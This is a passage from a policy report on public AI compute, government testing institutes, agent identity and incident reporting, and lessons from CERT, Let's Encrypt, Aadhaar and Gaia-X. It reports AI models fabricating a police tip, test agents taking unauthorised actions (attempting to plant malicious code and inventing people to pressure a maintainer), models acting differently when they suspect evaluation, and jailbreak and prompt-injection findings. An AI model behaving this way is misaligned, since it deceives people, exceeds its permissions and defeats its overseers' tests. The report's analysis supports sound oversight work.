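Researchers can start developing many safety methods on small models. A few chips are enough to develop a technique for tracing how a model represents a false statement, or for making a model harder to trick. Checking that the technique still works on a large model takes more chips, but a project with 19 could often do this with an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Public compute is most useful for this kind of work.

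Researchers can use public computing to measure the dangers of the newest private models only if they have access to those models. A university with 15,000 chips cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer provides access or a law requires the developer to do so.

Research into how dangerous behaviour emerges during training is the hardest to do cheaply. Scientists may need to train several large models that differ in one respect, or study versions of a model that its developer saved during training. The Apertus team published such versions, but for models well below frontier scale, so they would not show a behaviour that appears only in much larger models.

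Ball notes that leading companies have already tried most of the ideas that academics try, often at a larger scale. This weakens the case for public research as a source of discoveries, but not as a source of public knowledge, because the companies keep many of their results secret. If a university finds a flaw that a developer already knows about, everyone else can work on it too.

### How does public AI compare with regulation?

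Vincent and colleagues compare public AI with direct regulation in four respects: the experience it gives the state, its use of governments' skill in choosing suppliers, the risk of an uncompetitive product, and public participation. Most of these programmes have started since they wrote in 2023, so there is now some evidence on each point.

Universities run NAIRR's operations centre and partner organisations supply the computers, so technical expertise builds up mainly outside the agencies that might enforce AI rules, unless those agencies recruit from the programme or send staff to work in it. NSF officials gain useful experience in choosing projects and overseeing contracts, but this does not teach them how to judge a safety test.

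The claim about choosing suppliers has better support. Governments regularly bring companies and universities together on large projects, and Vincent and colleagues cite Covid-19 vaccines and the human genome project. NAIRR has attracted more than 25 private partners, but their contributions make the programme partly dependent on AI companies. Researchers who rely on a company for computing time or model access may hesitate to publish damaging findings about its products, and the company can end its support.

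Failing to compete is a much greater risk for a public model than for shared compute, because a researcher with no other computer will gladly use a slow one. Vincent and colleagues point out that even an unpopular model could train public staff and help set technical standards. Apertus may be valuable in these ways even if few people choose it over a commercial chatbot.

One argument for public AI is that citizens can use a public model and help to govern it, through hearings or even votes, whereas experts and insiders usually draft regulations. Existing programmes offer citizens much less say. NAIRR plans a forum for its users, most of whom are researchers and educators. CalCompute's consortium would reserve three of its 14 seats for labour organisations and three for public-interest groups, but it would disband after writing its plan. Elected legislatures also control regulators, so public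 AI is not the only democratically accountable approach.

### Lockwood's critique

The most detailed objection to public AI is Lockwood's 2024 essay *A critique of the call for public AI*, which draws on experience as a contractor in government supercomputing and later in the AI infrastructure business. It responds to a Vanderbilt University policy group that wanted the US government to build its own AI, including chips, data centres and models. The group argued that the government needs its own frontier models for safety research.

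Lockwood considers staffing the biggest obstacle. Leading AI engineers would have to be paid more than the president, and many would dislike the slow pace of government even if it matched their pay elsewhere. Funding would also be unreliable, because a data centre full of expensive chips could sit idle if Congress failed to pass a budget. Six idle weeks would waste about $14 million of a $750 million investment that lasts six years.

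Lockwood says that building a rival to the leading companies' models so that researchers can inspect it is "not tractable, full stop". Lockwood would have the government work with industry instead, as NSF and the Department of Energy have done for decades by paying contractors to run national laboratories and build supercomputers.

Advocates of public AI can reply that falling costs make small budgets go further. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a test programme that costs $13 million this year would cost $1 million next year. The estimate covers the cost of running models, but better methods are also making it cheaper to train a model of a given ability.

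The reply works well for public services and much academic research, which need only a good enough model. It works less well for a public frontier model, because private companies benefit from the same falling costs and have far more to spend. A public laboratory could match last year's best model more cheaply every year and still never match the current one. Lockwood's objection is therefore strong against a government-built frontier model but weak against NAIRR, which is close to the partnership Lockwood recommends.

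### Does public AI constrain private developers?

A free test from a university helps a developer that could not otherwise afford one, but it neither removes the pressure to keep up with rivals nor penalises a developer that skips testing.

A public model could put some competitive pressure on private suppliers. If hospitals could choose a public model with well-documented safeguards, a private supplier might have to offer similar ones. This pressure works for risks that fall on the customer, such as leaked patient records, but it works badly for catastrophic risks. A private model that helps someone make a biological weapon endangers everyone, including people who chose the public model.

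The Vanderbilt group did not expect public provision to do this job alone. Its definition of public AI, as quoted by Lockwood, also includes regulating private AI companies along the lines of public utilities. Building a public model would not by itself give the state more authority over other developers' models.

### Can public AI add to the danger?

Expanding public AI capability can increase misuse. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that a capable public model could help people make dangerous substances or find weaknesses in computer systems, and that openness can conflict with safety. An operator that offers a model as an online service can monitor and block users, but once it publishes the model's weights, it cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards.

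The danger added by public models and computing depends on what is already available. Apertus probably adds little, because stronger open-weight models existed when it came out. An EU gigafactory could add more, because a training run on 100,000 chips of the kind assumed above could pass California's frontier threshold in about a month. Its operators would therefore need to know who was training what.

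Screening projects on a shared computer would help if reviewers look for the right dangers. The NAIRR task force proposed ethical criteria based on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, but a project to design more dangerous viruses could satisfy all three. Public compute can also speed up AI progress in general, since most grants that make researchers more productive do so whether or not those researchers work on safety. A government that mainly wants safety research could reserve a share of the computing time for it.

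A publicly built model may also fall outside the rules for private ones. The EU's AI Act covers public bodies that develop AI, but it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out any risk from the federal government's lawful activities.

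## How do shared testing, identification and incident reporting work?

Public computing helps researchers study AI, but it doesn't show what an unreleased private model can do or whose agent caused a particular harm. Testing institutes examine unreleased models, and systems for identifying agents and reporting incidents help trace harm to whoever was running the agent. By late 2026, testing was the best established of these measures and had led developers to fix flaws. Governments and companies had made less progress on noticing and undoing harm after an agent had acted.

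### What testing institutes do

AISI and CAISI get access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with developers. Developers have some reason to agree, because the institutes can draw on government knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that companies lack. The institutes can test open-weight models without an agreement. In 2025, for example, CAISI tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found that agents built on the most secure of them were 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing.

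A testing institute with only a customer's access to a model may conclude that the model is harmless when a filter is blocking its harmful answers. Developers therefore sometimes give institutes deeper access. In 2025, to help AISI test its safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI provided versions of its models that do not refuse requests, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, and the written reasoning of the program that monitors users.

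AISI tests whether models can help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously, and how easily people can bypass their safeguards. It tests cyberattack skills on simulated networks called ranges, where an agent must complete a long series of steps without help. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts and another, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten. Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete a range, but they give only a rough estimate of its success rate, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%.

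The developer receives the findings privately, often with examples of prompts that defeated its safeguards, and decides how to respond. The institute may publish a summary. Neither institute certifies that a model is safe.

### Findings that led to fixes

In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a web browser for a customer. An attacker who combined them with instructions that hijacked the agent could have taken over the computer it was using and impersonated the customer on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

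AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software or retraining the filters that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic redesigned part of its own safeguards after the institutes found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request.

These cases are more direct evidence of a safety benefit than any yet available for frontier AI laws, because each links a finding to a change in a product. But they come from the companies' own accounts, published in September 2025, and most of the institutes' reports are private, so outsiders can't tell how many findings a developer ignored.

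Some safeguards appear to have improved, according to AISI's own figures. In December 2025, AISI compared two models released six months apart. Its testers needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model, and more than seven hours in the later one. They still found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

A test can also miss a problem because the testers did not try hard enough. In January 2025 CAISI's predecessor reported that the best existing attack hijacked an agent in 11% of attempts. Its researchers then designed new attacks, and the best one succeeded in 81%.

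Other problems appear only after a pre-release test has ended. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before letting its staff use Mythos Preview more widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour emerged later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The institute concludes that testing before release is necessary, but that developers should rely more on gradual release and continued monitoring.

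### Tools for identifying and restraining agents

Agent infrastructure is meant to help after release, when agents deal with websites, businesses and each other. Chan and colleagues describe several tools that build on one another.

Identity binding verifies who a person or company is and links that identity to an agent or its actions. The identity need not be public. Anyone can read a car's number plate, but only the registry has a record of who owns the car. Similarly, an intermediary could hold the identities of agents' users and disclose them when a court requires it.

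Certification adds claims about the agent itself, such as which tools it can use, how closely a person supervises it, or whether it deletes confidential information after a task. These claims are reliable only if the certifier checks them properly. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without, perhaps because untrustworthy websites had more to gain from appearing trustworthy.

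An agent ID is a unique identifier that can carry these certificates and a link to the user. It belongs to one running copy of an agent, because two copies of the same model can have different users, tools and memories. If an agent divides a harmful task among several helpers, the ID can connect their actions to the original agent. An ordinary website login can't do this, because each website's operator can see only what happens under its own login.

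A separate channel for agents lets a website apply special rules to them, such as a right to cancel mistaken orders. It could also make it harder for attackers to hide malicious instructions in a page's design. But agents that can already use the ordinary website have little reason to switch. Chan and colleagues suggest offering them faster or less restricted access, and warn that attracting them will get harder as agents get better at using pages designed for people.

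Rollback voids or reverses an agent's actions, much as a bank reverses a fraudulent payment, but it can make users careless. Suppose checking an agent's purchases takes $20 worth of a user's time a month and prevents an average of $50 in mistaken orders. A user who bears the losses will check. If the shop refunds every mistake, the user saves $20 by not checking and the shop loses $50. Making the user pay half of each loss would restore the incentive to check, since not checking would then cost the user $25.

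### What existed by late 2026

Identification is the most developed part of agent infrastructure. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent attaches a cryptographic signature to every request it sends to a website, so the website can confirm where the request came from. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, offers a way to check such signatures. Google and Alibaba sell identity services for agents that run on their cloud computers. A cryptographic signature identifies the agent, but not necessarily the user.

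Common standards for agent IDs are important because an ID is of little use if websites can't read it. In 2026 CAISI launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative with its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The agency's cybersecurity centre is studying how existing methods for logging in and granting permissions could work for agents. A Chinese standards committee is drafting national standards for agents' identity codes and credentials.

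Tools for detecting and remedying harm are less mature. Most monitoring happens inside individual companies' systems, so a developer can see what its agent sent but often not what happened next. Banks can reverse some payments and social networks can delete posts, but no general mechanism can undo an agent's actions across several services. Some popular agents ignore even simple conventions such as robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a website that automated programs should not visit.

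### Who reports incidents to whom

News of an AI incident can travel by several routes, and most of them are voluntary.

| Who reports | What they report | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, where a law requires it | Incidents serious enough to meet the legal definition | The EU's AI Office or a state agency |
| Developers, by choice | Unintended actions by their models | Affected organisations, governments and the public |
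| Testing institutes | Flaws in models, and incidents during their own tests | Developers, affected organisations and the public |
| Researchers, journalists and the public | Published accounts of harm | Public databases |
| Agents and those who deal with them (proposed) | Harm by other agents | Developers or a public body |

Anyone can submit an account of an incident to the AI Incident Database, which is public. Incident 1633, which has four reports attached, occurred in AISI's own testing in July 2026. The entry lists software developers and GitHub users as allegedly harmed, but AISI found no real-world harm. The two records are based on different ideas of harm, so simply adding up entries from several databases would give a misleading total.

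The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?*, an opinion article from July 2026, says that organisations report AI incidents "inconsistently, if at all" and calls for common reporting standards. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had proposed a common format with 29 criteria in 2025. A common format makes reports easier to compare, but does not oblige anyone to act on them. Chan and colleagues note that none of the public databases they examined commits a company or government to respond.

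Reporting also depends on somebody noticing the incident, which can be difficult even for the company that ran the model. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found Claude's three attacks on outside organisations by searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. The search missed a set of records that contained a fourth case, from January 2026. Staff found those records in August, when preparing for an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made the company gather its records again. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no further case as serious.

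Chan and colleagues suggest that agents could report harm they detect. This would be most useful for agents that people run on their own computers, where no company can monitor them. But it could also overwhelm officials with false reports, and a police website in Philadelphia has already received one from an AI model.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a website where the public can send the Philadelphia police information about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in and submitted the site's form. The tip was an invented eyewitness account, according to Sinkewicz's *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account* (2026).

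The website recorded the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers this and other cases, some on US government websites. The company had already notified each agency involved and briefed the White House.

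The table follows the case in order. It assumes that the tools existed and that both Anthropic and the website used them.

| Stage | What the tools could have changed | What they could not have changed |
|---|---|---|
| The test reaches the website | A separate channel could have kept agents away from the tip form | An agent that looked like a human visitor could still have used the ordinary form |
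| 18 July: the tip arrives | An agent ID could have shown that the sender was an AI model run by Anthropic | The ID would not have shown whether the tip was true |
| The next 81 days | A contact address in the ID could have let the website alert Anthropic the same day | A person or program would still have had to notice the tip among the spam |
| 7 October: Anthropic tells the police | A standard reporting channel could have brought the news sooner once Anthropic knew | No channel can carry news of an incident that nobody has noticed |
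| After the police know | A rollback could have removed the tip and any copies in other police systems | If detectives had acted on the tip, a rollback could not have restored their time or undone the distress to a victim's family |

The agent ID would probably have helped most, because it could have identified the sender of the anonymous message on the first day. It would have been most useful if the website automatically rejected or reported tips from agents. However, rejecting all such tips could block genuine ones, since a witness who writes poor English might reasonably ask an agent for help.

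A reporting deadline alone might have achieved little. The 81 days include the time Anthropic took to discover the tip and the time it then took to tell the police, and a deadline that starts at discovery would shorten only the second. Most legal definitions of a serious AI incident would also exclude a false tip that harmed nobody.

The spam filter, which is much older than AI agents, limited the damage, and none of the tools in the table would have needed to do as much. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That precaution required no shared infrastructure and would have prevented the tip had it been in place earlier.

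### When a test causes the incident

Testing institutes have had similar trouble. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in an AISI cybersecurity test acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities.

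In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real, publicly used software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The investigation found no harm, but AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

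The test consisted of 122 runs with seven models, and AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs. Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a rate of about 21%. The other was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for Mythos 5 may not apply elsewhere, because some runs had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules, and agents in later runs found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

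AISI now requires staff to justify giving a test internet access, and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test. It worked with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agent had left and warn the people it had contacted. AISI also planned an independent review by METR. Anthropic made changes too, including real-time blocking and alerts during tests, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

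Cutting tests off from the internet completely would be safer, but testers would miss some of what they need to know. AISI had never seen a model try to deceive real people in this way, and could not have seen it in a closed simulation with no real people. A reasonable compromise is to let an agent download approved tools but block it from sending anything out, which is close to the finer network controls that AISI is building.

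### Do models behave differently in tests?

A behavioural test is informative only if the model would act the same way outside the test, which is increasingly doubtful. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

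The problem also affects less capable models. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the Philadelphia tip. One set of tests gave the model opportunities to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame somebody for financial crimes. The model often stated that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative and chose not to publish the full results.

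In the worst case, such a test could easily miss misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, but never when it suspects a test. In 200 runs, it would misbehave about 20 times if it took them all to be real. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, the expected number falls to 0.8, and there is a 45% chance that the testers see no misbehaviour.

Real models are less consistent than that. In October AISI published a follow-up to its July incident. Researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said when asked separately that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were being tested. Their better behaviour could reflect better training, a stronger suspicion of being watched, or both.

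Test awareness weakens evidence of safety more than evidence of danger. A model that completes a simulated cyberattack has the skills to do so, even if it detects the simulation. But if it fails or refuses, it may be incapable or well behaved, or it may be acting differently because it detected the test. This strengthens the case for monitoring models in real use, although the tools for that are the least mature.

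### Privacy and evasion

A system that identifies agents' users also collects information about what those users do. That could be a problem for websites like Philadelphia's, because some witnesses will come forward only if nobody can identify them. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and endanger people whose identities leak. An ID could keep the user's name secret and reveal only that an agent sent a message, or that a real person is responsible for it. But hackers and governments would then have reason to target the intermediary that held the names.

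IDs create security risks of their own. An attacker could steal one and pose as a trusted agent. If records of an agent's activity leaked, an attacker could learn which websites it often visits and plant malicious instructions there.

People who intend harm can run an agent without an ID. A website can treat a missing ID as a warning sign, but this works only if most legitimate agents have one. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a website, and ten are malicious and have no ID. If 95% of the legitimate agents have IDs, about one in six agents without an ID is malicious, and the website can reasonably block them all. If only 20% of the legitimate agents have IDs, about one in 80 agents without an ID is malicious, and blocking them all would turn away almost 800 legitimate agents to stop ten malicious ones.

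## What did earlier shared infrastructure achieve?

Identity systems for AI agents are too new to have much of a record, but older shared systems have records going back decades. Advocates of building shared infrastructure often cite internet security, encrypted web connections, and India's digital identity and payment systems. Safety and innovation improved together in parts of all three, but laws or dominant companies were partly responsible. Gaia-X, a European cloud project without similar pressure from laws or dominant companies, achieved much less.

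### Responding to attacks on the internet

On 2 November 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *1988 Morris Worm* estimates that it infected about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers on the internet within hours. No organisation had the job of responding. According to Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security*, two scientists at DARPA, the US military's research agency, led the response while university researchers analysed the worm. The network was so clogged that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, three miles away.

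Twelve days after the attack, Carnegie Mellon University had a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which became a central place to report flaws and get help. Other organisations formed their own teams, and in 1990 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) linked them. By the mid-2010s FIRST had 313 teams in 68 countries. The Carnegie Mellon team had 250 staff and a budget of $70 million, mostly from the US government. William Scherlis, one of the two DARPA scientists, thinks it was right to have many teams instead of one, because "Nobody would trust that team sufficiently."

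The teams also needed common names. In the 1990s two security products might use different names for the same flaw, so a buyer couldn't easily tell what each one covered. In 1999 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, launched a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each publicly known flaw a number. It began with 321 entries and added about 40,000 in 2024. The government pays MITRE to run it, and hundreds of companies and other organisations assign numbers to flaws in their own areas. A start-up can now sell a program that finds flaws, and its customers can use the CVE numbers to match the results to other companies' repairs.

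CVE spread mainly because it was free and became more useful as more people adopted it. Mandatory rules based on the catalogue came later. Since November 2021 the US cybersecurity agency has ordered civilian federal agencies to repair flaws that attackers are known to exploit, listing each by its CVE number and setting a deadline. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, found in 2024 that federal agencies were 56% more likely than other organisations to meet those deadlines.

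It is much harder to say how many attacks all this prevented. Reports to the original CERT rose from six in 1988 to 137,529 in 2003, after which the team stopped publishing the count, but the internet had also grown enormously in that time and reporting had become easier.

In one well-documented failure, a repair was available but many users had not installed it. Microsoft published the repair, for a serious flaw in Windows, on 14 March 2017. On 12 May a worm called WannaCry used that flaw to attack more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England, whose IT staff had had nearly two months to install the repair.

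The catalogue has also come close to failing. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its government contract would expire the next day, and the US cybersecurity agency extended it at the last moment.

### Encrypting the web

HTTPS encrypts what passes between a browser and a website, so that nobody in between can read or alter it. The website needs a certificate from an organisation that browsers trust, confirming that an encryption key belongs to that web address. Before 2015 most website owners had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it.

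The non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) made certificates free and automated most of the work of getting one, through a service called Let's Encrypt. A program on the website's server requests a certificate. Let's Encrypt replies with a random value, which the program publishes at the web address. If Let's Encrypt finds the value there, it concludes that the program controls the address and issues the certificate. The program repeats the process before the certificate expires, without the owner's help.

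Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cisco, Akamai and IdenTrust paid for the launch of Let's Encrypt. IdenTrust, an established certificate company, also vouched for the new service, so browsers accepted its certificates from the start. The service's planned budget for 2019 was about $3.6 million, or less than three cents for each of the more than 150 million websites it served.

According to ISRG's *10 years* (2025), the share of web connections that use encryption rose from below 30% to about 80% worldwide in roughly five years, and has stayed there. In the United States it is close to 95%. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 94.6% of the requests observed by the internet company Cloudflare in mid-2026 were encrypted. Estimates differ because some count websites and others count page loads or individual requests.

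Google also encouraged websites to encrypt. In 2014 it began to favour encrypted sites slightly in its search results. Its browser, Chrome, started to label some unencrypted pages "Not secure" in January 2017, and all of them in July 2018. Website owners who ignored this risked losing visitors, because Chrome was the most popular browser. Law played a smaller part, though the US government ordered its own agencies to encrypt their public websites by the end of 2016.

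Free certificates made encryption less expensive for website owners, and the warnings gave them more reason to use it. Because the two overlapped, nobody can say how much of the growth each one caused. Josh Aas, who runs ISRG, writes in *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025), "We can't claim all the credit."

Innovation benefited too. Small websites got free protection that large companies had been paying for, and browser makers could reserve new features, such as web apps that work offline, for encrypted sites. But a certificate confirms who controls a web address, not whether that person is honest. According to the security company PhishLabs, 84% of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, used HTTPS by the end of 2020. An ID for AI agents would have the same limitation.

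The success of Let's Encrypt has also made the web depend heavily on one small non-profit. Let's Encrypt served 65.3% of the websites whose certificate provider W3Techs (2026) could identify.

### Identity and payments in India

Since 2010, India's government has given more than a billion people an Aadhaar number, a 12-digit identity number linked to their fingerprints and iris scans. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), launched in 2016, lets a customer of one bank instantly pay a customer of another using any approved app. A non-profit company owned by banks runs UPI, which carried more than 20 billion payments in August 2025.

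The World Bank's surveys found that the share of Indian adults with a financial account rose from 35% in 2011 to 80% in 2017 and 89% in 2024. Aadhaar contributed by letting banks confirm a new customer's identity in minutes. But in 2014 the government also began a campaign to get banks to open free basic accounts, and it paid more welfare benefits into them. In 2017 nearly half of account holders had not used their account in the past year, so the early growth in accounts overstates how much people's lives changed.

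There is better evidence that UPI led to new services. Shashwat Alok and colleagues (2024) compared areas whose main banks joined UPI early with areas whose banks joined late. They estimate that a 10% increase in UPI payments raised the supply of credit by about 7%. People without a borrowing history could show lenders a record of payments instead, and new financial companies did much of the lending.

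Government pressure helped both systems spread. A 2016 law allowed officials to demand an Aadhaar number from people claiming benefits. That November, the government cancelled banknotes worth 86% of the cash in circulation, which drove many people to digital payments. Since 2020 it has banned fees on most UPI payments to shops and paid banks a subsidy instead. Two private apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, handle about four-fifths of all UPI payments.

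The identity system has also harmed some of the people it was meant to help. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied the state of Jharkhand, where officials chose at random which areas would start checking fingerprints at shops that supply subsidised food. The checks alone did not reduce theft, and households that had not yet linked their ration card to Aadhaar lost about a tenth of their benefits on average. Theft fell when the state began using the shops' electronic records to decide how much grain to send them, but genuine claimants also received less.

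The same researchers had found much better results in Andhra Pradesh, where a different fingerprint system cut theft from a public works programme by about 41% without shutting out genuine workers. People there who had no card, or whose fingerprints the machine rejected, could collect their money in other ways. The harm in Jharkhand therefore came largely from how the state used the technology.

Legal protection for privacy came long after Aadhaar. In January 2018 a reporter for *The Tribune*, an Indian newspaper, paid 500 rupees (about $8) for a login that showed the personal details linked to any Aadhaar number. Later that year the Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare and tax, but stopped companies from demanding it. Parliament did not pass a general data protection law until 2023, and most of the duties it places on companies start only in 2027.

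### India's AI guidelines

A committee appointed by India's technology ministry drew on this experience in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (November 2025). It concluded that India did not yet need a separate AI law and recommended a "techno-legal" approach alongside existing laws and voluntary measures. This approach builds legal requirements into technical systems so that "digital architecture enforces what law requires".

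The committee's main example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI Training. Suppose a start-up wants to train a model on a hospital's scans:

1. The two sign an electronic contract, in a form that software can read, which limits the purpose of the training.
2. The start-up sends its model to a secure computing environment, where the training takes place. The start-up never sees the scans.
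3. The training process adds random noise, a method called differential privacy, so that the finished model reveals little about any one patient.
4. The start-up takes away the trained model, and a record remains of which data it used and with whose permission.

In its basic form, differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one patient's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where the designers choose ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so one patient's record can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely. A smaller ε protects patients better but requires more noise, which can make the model less accurate.

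The committee acknowledges this loss of performance and DEPA's "limited role" once a model is trained. The second limit matters more for frontier AI. DEPA could prove that a developer kept to a contract, but it would not stop the finished model from helping someone plan a cyberattack. It also would not affect a foreign model whose developer never asked for Indian data. A Project Syndicate column in Gulf Times calls built-in safeguards "far more scalable" than regulation alone, but gives no figures. Its examples are mostly systems for identity, payments and data sharing, where designers know in advance what they want to prevent.

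So far India has put more of the committee's institutions in place than its technical safeguards. In April 2026 the ministry set up a group of ministers and senior officials to coordinate AI policy (IAPP, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*), and then a committee of experts to advise it. DEPA for AI Training has got only as far as a handbook, published on 31 October (webindia123, *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training*, 2026). *India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026) describes it as a draft, with pilots in finance and healthcare still to come. According to the draft, it could be worth $500 billion to India's economy by 2030, but no pilot has yet tested that figure.

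The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents, to which companies could report without fear of penalties. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary published by the Press Information Bureau in February, schedules the database for the medium term. The summary also lists new binding rules on AI-generated content, including faster deadlines for taking down harmful material. India was therefore adding legal duties before the technical safeguards were ready.

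The government has since changed its mind about a separate law. In October its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the risks of AI now warranted one, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Vaishnaw had promised a consultation paper within a month, but on 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that it was late. The opinion article *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) supports building on India's digital infrastructure but calls for a law that holds the state to the same standard as business. Aadhaar's history supports that demand, because state officials turned away people who were entitled to food.

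### Gaia-X

Germany and France announced Gaia-X in 2019 to make Europe less dependent on American cloud companies. Its founders wanted common rules and software, rather than one large European provider, so that customers could combine services from many providers and move data between them. Membership fees funded the association behind it, and public grants paid for many related projects.

The association's members soon fell out. AI Now Institute's *Why Europe's Cloud Ambitions Have Failed*, an interview with a former chief executive of Gaia-X, describes "bitter battles" among members that included Microsoft and Amazon. In *European ambitions captured by American clouds*, Baur (2026) finds it paradoxical that a project meant to contest these companies' power admitted them. Nextcloud, a German software company and early member, complained that such compromises had "diluted" the project, according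 to Data Center Dynamics' *Gaia-X*.

Synergy Research Group estimates that European companies' share of their own cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. Much of that fall came before Gaia-X had produced anything, so the project didn't cause the decline, but it didn't reverse it either. The Gaia-X association says it never set out to create "an EU Cloud", but the results are modest even by its narrower aim. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Data economy* concludes that the project has produced a solid set of rules but has yet to prove that the market wants them. The aerospace and nuclear power industries were the first to test Gaia-X's 2025 release.

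Let's Encrypt gave website owners something useful within minutes, whereas Gaia-X mostly offered specifications that providers first had to adopt. With few providers using the specifications, customers had little reason to ask for them, and without that demand providers gained little from adopting them. A law or a dominant buyer could have broken this deadlock. The largest cloud companies had no interest in breaking it, because customers can leave more easily when their data is easy to move. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act.

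### Why frontier AI is a harder case

Free certificates worked because millions of website owners would encrypt their sites if doing so was free and took no effort. Frontier developers are few and rich, so the price of a test matters much less to them than the delay. Google could also push website owners towards HTTPS because it controlled their access to visitors, but in frontier AI it is one of the companies that would need to be pushed.

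In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) wants countries to copy the way CERTs spread, by building many testing institutes and connecting them. But Komaitis notes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was. A university could study the Morris worm because it had a copy of the worm, while a testing institute needs a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. Having few developers does make it easier to agree on some things, such as a format for incident reports.

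Frontier models are also poorly understood. Software can check in seconds whether someone controls a web address. A CVE entry usually describes a specific flaw in specific versions of a program, and an engineer can often remove it by changing a few lines of code. A model's ability to help with a biological weapon, however, isn't located in any line of code. A shared catalogue of jailbreaks would be useful, but many of the jailbreaks in it would have no complete fix.

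The people who built the older systems could learn from failures and then fix them, but a pandemic or the theft of a frontier model could not be corrected in this way. The Morris worm crippled computers for a few days until their owners removed it. In 2020 Let's Encrypt found a mistake in its checks that affected about three million certificates, and website owners could replace them for free. In India some families missed food, which was a permanent harm, but the state could still correct the system before the next month's rations.

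## Does infrastructure work if its use is voluntary?

A frontier developer may gain business by skipping a test that its rivals carry out, whereas a website gained nothing over its rivals by staying unencrypted. Voluntary infrastructure for AI can therefore work only if skipping it brings little advantage or something else rewards companies for taking part. By December 2026 several leading American developers were taking part in government review of their models, and two had let outside assessors work inside the company, although no American law required any of them to continue.

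### A game with two developers

In an example with invented figures, two equal developers, A and B, are each about to release a model and must decide whether to test it thoroughly. Testing costs $10 million and brings the tester $6 million in benefits, such as fewer failures after release. It also spares other people $20 million of harm. If only one developer skips testing, it releases first and takes $5 million of business from its rival.

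The table shows what each developer gains or loses, in millions of dollars, with A's result first.

| | B tests | B skips |
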